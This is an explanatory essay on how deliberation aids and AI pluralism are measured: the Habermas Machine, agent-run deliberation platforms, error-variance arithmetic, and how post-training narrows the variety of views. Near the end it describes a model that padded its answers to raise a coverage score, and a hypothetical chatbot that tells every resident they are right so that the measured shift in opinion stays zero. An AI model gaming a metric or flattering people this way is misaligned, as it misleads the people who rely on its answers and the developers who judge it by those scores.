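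A council needs a single statement when it has to pass a by-law, sign a contract or put a question on a ballot. Several statements are more useful earlier, when councillors want to know what residents think or which options to cost. A single statement at that stage might hide a choice the council has not made yet. But a council that receives one statement for each camp still has to choose between them. It could use several statements to map the positions first, then draft a single one.

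A single statement can also report several views, so the methods differ less than they appear to. The 2026 assessment counts statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a kind of common ground. The council could use such a statement to see which points to put to a vote.

Both methods rely on a model to predict people's preferences. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues that models do this poorly on contested topics, where a guarantee of representation is most valuable. Its evidence comes mainly from general-purpose models answering surveys, whereas the Habermas Machine's predictor was specially trained. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their system outperformed one built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions alone. In either case, organisers can check the predictions by asking people to rate the final statements.

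### A decision that people accept

People may accept a decision that is wrong, so acceptance and correctness need separate measures. Endorsement is the obvious measure of acceptance, but an average can hide dissent. Organisers should therefore report the minority's endorsement separately, along with how much weight the group statement gives the minority's views.

They should also consider people who refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen any AI-written statements, and seeing some might have changed their minds. But if sceptics don't take part, high endorsement among participants is weak evidence of what the whole city thinks.

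Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions whether deliberation should aim for agreement. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that he saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion rather than its goal. Habermas seems to have had a similar complaint. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) cites a German newspaper report in which he said the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

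Suppose ten residents discuss car-free streets for a day, come to understand one another's reasons and then vote six to four. Most people would call that a successful deliberation, but it might count as a failure on a measure of endorsement. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because the process was fair, even if they disagree with parts of it. That may be so, but the system still selects the statement it predicts people will rank highest, and it doesn't separately measure whether they understand what they still disagree about.

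Palomo Hernández adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. Participants didn't set the agenda either, since a language model proposed the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Privacy stops anyone from dominating the discussion or shaming a dissenter, but the 2026 assessment accepts that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed.

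A participant who is unhappy with the text also needs to know what happened to their contribution. Zaghouani proposes software that links each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. The system would test a link by rewriting the clause without that contribution and comparing the two versions. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if they belonged to an under-represented group.

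Zaghouani also proposes a penalty for *erasure*, the loss of important critiques:

Erasure = Σ importance of critique × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

If Carla's critique has an importance of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. A revision that mentions family members who give lifts might raise the similarity to 0.9 and reduce the penalty to 0.1. Nobody has tested the proposal on real groups. Like other similarity scores, this one could fail to distinguish a clause that grants an exemption from one that rejects it, so Carla would have to read the clause herself.

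### A decision that is right

When a decision depends on facts, the case for including different people is partly mathematical.

Suppose *n* people guess a number whose true value is *t*. Call each guess *gᵢ* and the average guess *m*. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the guess to the group's average and the distance from that average to the truth:

gᵢ − t = (gᵢ − m) + (m − t)

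Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives:

(1/n) Σ (gᵢ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − m)² + 2(m − t) × (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − m) + (m − t)²

The middle term is zero, because the distances above and below an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the variance, which measures how much the guesses differ. Rearranging gives:

Group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

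For example, three councillors guess how many delivery vans use a street each day. They say 40, 50 and 66, and the true number is 50. Their average is 52, so the group's squared error is 2² = 4. The other two quantities are:

Average individual squared error = (100 + 0 + 256) / 3 = 118.67

Variance = (144 + 4 + 196) / 3 = 114.67

The difference is 4, as the identity requires. The guess of 66 was far off, but it offset the guess of 40.

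More variety reduces the group's error only if the average individual error rises by less than the variance does. If all three councillors had guessed 52, the variance would be 0, the average individual error would be 4, and the group's error would still be 4. A discussion that moved the councillors from 40, 50 and 66 to a unanimous 52 would therefore not make the group any more accurate. For the same reason, the rise in agreement in the Habermas Machine experiments is not evidence of more accurate decisions.

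The identity applies to numerical guesses that a group averages. It doesn't apply to whether quieter streets are worth longer walks, because that question has no true value to compare answers with. It also leaves out the search for new options, where variety may help in another way. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that diverse groups explore more possible solutions and are slower to settle on a wrong one. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid for decades while a few kept working on the bacterial explanation that proved correct.

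Singer and Garzino Demo expect teams of different AI agents to have the same advantages, but that depends on whether the agents really differ. If three agents share a flaw in their training and guess 60, 61 and 62 vans, their average squared error is 121.67 and the variance of their guesses is only 0.67. The group's squared error is 121, so consulting three agents is hardly better than consulting one.

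### Whether AI participants differ from one another

Residents have limited time, so some developers let AI agents deliberate for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. The agent can then join discussions unprompted, write an opinion from its notes, propose group statements and rank those proposed by other agents. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings. Users can also have their agent interview them again about a particular topic.

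By May 2026 the platform had collected 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words.

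Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed, so people with unusual views may have been more likely to take part. Stock phrases also raise similarity even when positions differ. But agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that much of the content came from the models themselves.

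Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, since agents take part while their users are away and a weekly email shows each user just one of their agent's actions. A less likely explanation is that all 83 were satisfied.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two AI models as judges. The platform's own method produced the most representative statements, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. They gave statements from a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9, but disagreed about whether those statements represented the agents. On that question, one judge preferred them to a simple baseline in 26% of clear verdicts and the other in 87%. So it is unclear how much representation a council would have to give up for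 a concrete plan.

*The Deliberative Deficit*, published in August 2026, studies discussions held entirely among AI agents. It uses 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 runs and only answered surveys in the rest. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, scoring 2.94 out of 4 compared with 2.98.

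The agents' survey answers were much less like people's. At the start, the average distance between two participants' answers was 18.8 points for people and about 6.5 for agents. Discussion brought people's answers 1.21 points closer together but moved the agents' answers 0.26 to 0.37 points further apart. The agents started closer together partly because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with randomness turned off. Groups that mixed models from different companies started about 9.5 points apart, roughly half the distance for people.

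To check whether a group reasons better after a discussion, the paper uses the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "disabled people need to reach the shops by car", and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their policy rankings correlate, then take the gap between the two correlations:

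Index = 1 − 2 × average gap over all pairs

If two residents' ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. If the rankings correlated at −0.2 instead, the gap would be 1 and the index −1, because two people with very similar concerns would rank the policies in almost unrelated ways. Residents who disagree about both considerations and policies can still score highly, and agreement alone doesn't give a group a high score. The index therefore fits Volpe's objection better than endorsement does.

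The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and 0.03 in the AI groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and got worse on some ethical ones. In a pilot with 60 discussions, the agents played personas based on real participants' answers. This raised their starting distance to 27.7, above the human level, but the index did not improve. The pilot was small, so it is only weak evidence that developers can add variety without getting the benefits people get from discussing their differences.

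These results count against replacing residents with agents, but they are weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, whose opinions, critiques and votes come from people. *The Deliberative Deficit* separately objects that the system's high rankings can't show whether participants worked through their differences or the model merely found wording that nobody minded. People's positions changed after mediation, which suggests that more than wording was involved. But this doesn't show that they understood one another's reasons, and the experiments did not measure the index.

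### A test with something at stake

Testing this aim requires real groups with a real decision to make. The council could promise to debate and vote on the text each group of residents produces. People would then have a reason to bargain hard or misstate their views, as they might in ordinary use. Organisers would also have to recruit extra members of the association to learn how the procedure treats them.

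They would randomly assign each group to one of three procedures. Some groups would use the AI mediator. Others would have a professional human mediator who, like the AI, receives critiques and revises the text, which the human mediators in the 2024 experiment did not do. The rest would read the same information and vote on the council's existing options, so that the council could tell whether either kind of mediation was worth the effort.

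Because members of a group influence one another, researchers would compare groups rather than individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (*d* = 0.5) between two procedures, they would need about 64 groups per procedure. With five people in each group, that is 320 people per procedure. Detecting a small difference would take about six times as many.

Participants would rate their group's text, but those ratings shouldn't be the main outcome. To measure acceptance, the researchers could calculate the Deliberative Reason Index before and after the discussion. They could also ask participants some weeks after the council's vote whether they still accept the decision, and report the losing side's answers separately. They should ask residents who weren't in any of the groups the same question, since the plan affects them too.

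To measure accuracy, researchers could ask each member, before and after the discussion, to forecast how many cars will use the neighbouring streets a year after the change. The city would then count the cars, and the researchers could use the error identity to tell whether a group's forecast improved because its members became better informed or because their mistakes offset one another. The council could adopt any of the options, so the researchers would need to collect a forecast for each one before the vote.

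## Where the measures disagree about the same answers

Most studies so far have applied one measure to their own set of answers, so they can't show how often the choice of measure changes the conclusion. Scoring the same answers with several measures makes disagreements easier to see.

### Three answers about one city centre

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A city asks a chatbot whether to close its centre to cars. Group P, 60% of residents, wants full closure. Group Q, 30%, wants closure with exemptions, and group R, 10%, wants to keep current access. Answer A argues for P's view, answer B briefly gives P's and Q's views, and answer C gives all three at length. Members of each group rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it represents their view, and from 0 to 1 for how much they approve of the answer.

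| Answer | Representation: P, Q, R | Approval: P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6, 1.8, 1.6 | 0.85, 0.30, 0.25 |
| B | 4.1, 4.0, 2.2 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.45 |
| C | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 |

These ratings produce the following scores.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (groups with a mean representation rating of at least 4) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | C |
| Approval from the least satisfied group | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | C |
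| Average approval across all residents | 0.625 | 0.687 | 0.610 | B |
| Gap in approval between P and Q | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 | B, which both groups prefer to C |
| Groups with approval of at least 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

C wins on coverage and on the approval of the least satisfied group. B has the highest average approval:

0.6 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.687

C's approval is 0.10 lower than B's in each of P and Q, and 0.13 higher in R. C's average is lower because P and Q make up nine in ten residents.

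B is also the best answer under maximum equal approval if P and Q are the two sides of the dispute. The gap between P's and Q's approval is the same for B and C, but both groups like B more, so B dominates C. If R counts as a third side, B no longer dominates C, because R prefers C. C also comes much closer to equal approval, since the widest gap between any two groups is 0.04 for C and 0.27 for B. Stray and colleagues' method for choosing sides would guarantee R representation only if there were ten sides.

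Even A would score highest if testers counted a group as covered when its approval reached 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a rating of 4 on a five-point scale. A would then cover one group, and the other two answers would cover none.

Coverage can also change a lot when the ratings barely do. If every group gave C a 3.9 instead of a 4.0, its coverage would fall from 1 to 0. Coverage also depends on how testers divide people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when the outputs of several models are combined with equal weights, splitting a perspective in two gives it more influence. Similarly, if testers divided P into people who want cleaner air and people who want less noise, and both groups felt represented by A, A's coverage would rise from 1/3 to 2/4, even though neither the answer nor anybody's opinion had changed.

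A fourth possibility is a model that argues only one view in each answer, giving P's view in 60% of its answers, Q's in 30% and R's in 10%. These shares match the population exactly, so the model fully satisfies distributional pluralism. But the chance that a randomly chosen resident reads their own group's view is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and for a member of R it is 0.1.

Matching the population also ranks models that always repeat one answer in a surprising order. If an answer with several positions is split equally among them, the total variation distance from the residents' shares is 0.40 for a model that always gives A, 0.20 for B and 0.27 for C. Always giving B comes closest, even though B never mentions R's view.

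None of these numbers measures what readers understood or whether anyone's opinion changed. Members of R felt represented by C, but a supporter of closure may have stopped reading before reaching R's reasons.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

There is less real evidence of such conflicts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between their OvertonScores and the Model Slant study's ratings of political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions common to both studies. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures was −0.32.

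Seven models are too few to establish the relationship. By the standard formula, if coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be positive. One model, o4-mini, may account for much of the correlation, because it had by far the highest coverage of the seven and was the second most slanted in the Model Slant ranking.

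Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic centrist answer that omits minority views, while a model that presents several views may seem biased when readers compare it with another. But Fu and colleagues observe that a judge asked to predict OvertonBench ratings often prefers an answer that takes one side to one that presents several views. One-sided answers, such as o4-mini's argument for strict carbon rules, may therefore have raised both coverage and perceived slant.

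Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions in their version of the benchmark to avoid penalising many-sided answers. The judge checks whether at least one clear perspective in the answer matches the person's opinion, and doesn't lower the rating merely because other perspectives appear. They acknowledge that this measures something different. A member of R who finds their case in the third paragraph of C but resents the first two might feel poorly represented under the original question and still count as included under the new one.

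*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) overstates what the correlation shows. The paper places nine measures of model behaviour in one mathematical framework, which separates the position of a model's answers from the range of views they span. It cites the OvertonBench result as "proving" that covering several viewpoints differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The two do differ, because an answer can be neutral while representing nobody, but a correlation across seven models is too little evidence to prove it.

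Results for two Llama models also suggest that the measures may conflict. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Meta reported that Llama 4 responded with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. But on OvertonBench, Llama 3.3 had higher coverage than Llama 4 on both sets of questions, whether or not the score gave larger groups more weight. The differences in unweighted coverage were small, so they don't show that reducing the lean lowered coverage, but there is no sign that it raised coverage either.

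The largest set of human ratings on the same answers, from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, shows less disagreement, with different rating questions giving similar results. This may be mostly because the questions were asked together. If it isn't, the wording of the question matters less than how testers combine the ratings of different groups. In the hypothetical city, too, A, B or C can win on approval ratings alone, depending on how testers combine them.

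### More views in each answer, less variety between answers

Distributional and Overton pluralism can change in opposite directions when developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. One of its datasets contained 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

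The chat model's answers to the same question were much more alike than the base model's. The average overlap in vocabulary between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means they use the same words. But far more of the chat model's answers presented both sides, while most of the base model's gave a plain yes or no. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

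Lake and colleagues then used a second dataset of open-ended questions to check what the chat model had left out. When a base model's answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. They concluded that most of the apparent loss of variety came from removing poor answers and combining the useful information from several answers into one.

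That result comes from Llama 2, which is long out of date. The "both" category also gives full credit to an answer that covers two sides, even if it leaves out many other positions. OvertonBench later found that single answers from newer models covered only about 40% of viewpoints, so any shift towards Overton pluralism was far from complete.

The workshop version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* called for separate measures of variety in wording and in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used both on 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, including the base model. They collected 16 answers from each version to each prompt, across 15 tasks. The two main assistant versions kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, while variety in wording stayed stable or increased, so their answers mostly expressed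 the same content in different words.

The training data made a large difference. The version that learned from the written reasoning of two other models lost 78% of its variety in meaning on PRISM's questions, many of which concern values. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning, without first copying example answers, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average across the tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the loss of diversity occurs mainly because training removes bad answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. It was 83% on an instruction-following test and 38% on a programming test. Removing bad answers therefore explains part of the loss, but only a small part on some tasks. The same check isn't possible for contested questions, because they have no agreed correct answers.

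Karouzos and colleagues did not count the viewpoints in each answer, so their findings don't refute the other half of Lake and colleagues' result. A model that always gave answer C in slightly different words would have perfect coverage but almost no variety in meaning between answers. Low variety can also be accurate. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model's answers should be concentrated if the people it is meant to match strongly agree.

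Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked at which topics become more or less prominent after training. They asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They found that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of perspectives. But in their example prompt, they ask for the best approach "in a sentence", which leaves little room for several views. A test like this can show whether solutions vary less from answer to answer, but not whether longer answers would have included more of them.

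Peter and colleagues also cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models produced a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches. Removal of nonsense is a less plausible explanation here, because web pages are already written for readers.

### What happens when a developer optimises the wrong measure

Choosing the wrong measure does more damage when a developer trains a model to score better on it. Training of this kind can undermine any of the four aims.

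A developer who wants readers to understand a dispute might train for coverage. When Fu and colleagues trained a model without a reward for keeping its perspectives distinct, it started to pad its answers. On questions with five reference perspectives, it scored 53.9 out of 100 for coverage and 91.4 for distinctness, compared with 54.6 and 97.7 for the version with the reward. The padding would have given a reader more text but no more viewpoints. Neither version's training depended on whether a reader could explain the opposing case afterwards.

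To limit persuasion, a developer might train a chatbot to keep the average change in opinion at zero. Suppose the chatbot tells every resident of the hypothetical city that they are right. On a ten-point scale, P's support for closure rises by 1 point, while support in Q and R falls by 1.5:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0

The chatbot appears to have no influence, but the two camps are now 2.5 points further apart. The slight rise in the spread of opinions in the DeliberationBench experiment may be a mild case of this.

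For voice, the danger is that training on everyone's ratings turns a slight preference into near-total dominance. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain why with the standard formula for training on rewards. If every answer for P's view earns Δ more reward than every answer for R's, then:

Odds of P's view after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ)

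Here *e* is about 2.718, and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. If the two views were equally likely before training and βΔ is 1, P's view appears in 73% of the answers that give one of the two. If βΔ is 5, it appears in over 99%. A slightly higher average rating for P's view can therefore make R's view almost disappear.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the lost view was still available on request. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always favour one side in everyday decisions where two cultural values conflict, such as individual autonomy and loyalty to a group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life not covered in training. With more training, they became worse at choosing the other side when told to. So a member of R who asked such a model to argue for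 car access might get P's view anyway.

The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested view, and only rarely because they refused. When Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to recognise the matching answer, its ability to follow either view recovered from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a preferred view without removing its ability to follow others. The experiments deliberately used one-sided training, so they don't show how much of this ability commercial chatbots have lost.

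To correct one-sided defaults, Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target share for each view and penalising a model that departs from it. In two small experiments, the penalty moved the model's views on one value closer to the target while the model was being trained to favour one side of a different value. However, they compare the target with the model's pooled answers to many questions. A model could meet a 60–30–10 target by arguing P's view on six topics, Q's on three and R's on one. If the city centre was among the six, R's view would never appear in answers about it. A developer using this method to give groups a voice would also have to check each topic separately.

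Collective decision-making can suffer if a developer trains for average approval. The averages in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* show when this would favour a one-sided answer. Liberals rated the answer for their own side 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69, while conservatives rated them 0.47 and 0.68. In a population that is 80% liberal, the averages are:

One-sided answer: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.694

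Balanced answer: 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.688

The one-sided answer's average approval is 0.006 higher, although it lowers the minority's approval by 0.21. It scores higher only if liberals make up at least about 78% of the population, and an answer that argues the conservative side needs the same share of conservatives. So in a city with a large enough majority, a chatbot trained for average approval would learn to drop the text that both sides could accept.

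Wu and Bodhwani recommend that developers who pursue agreement or help for the worst-off group also report any change in coverage or in the match with the population's views. In the hypothetical city, a developer who replaced C with B would report that average approval rose by 0.077 and coverage fell from 1 to 2/3, and residents could see that R's view was no longer included.
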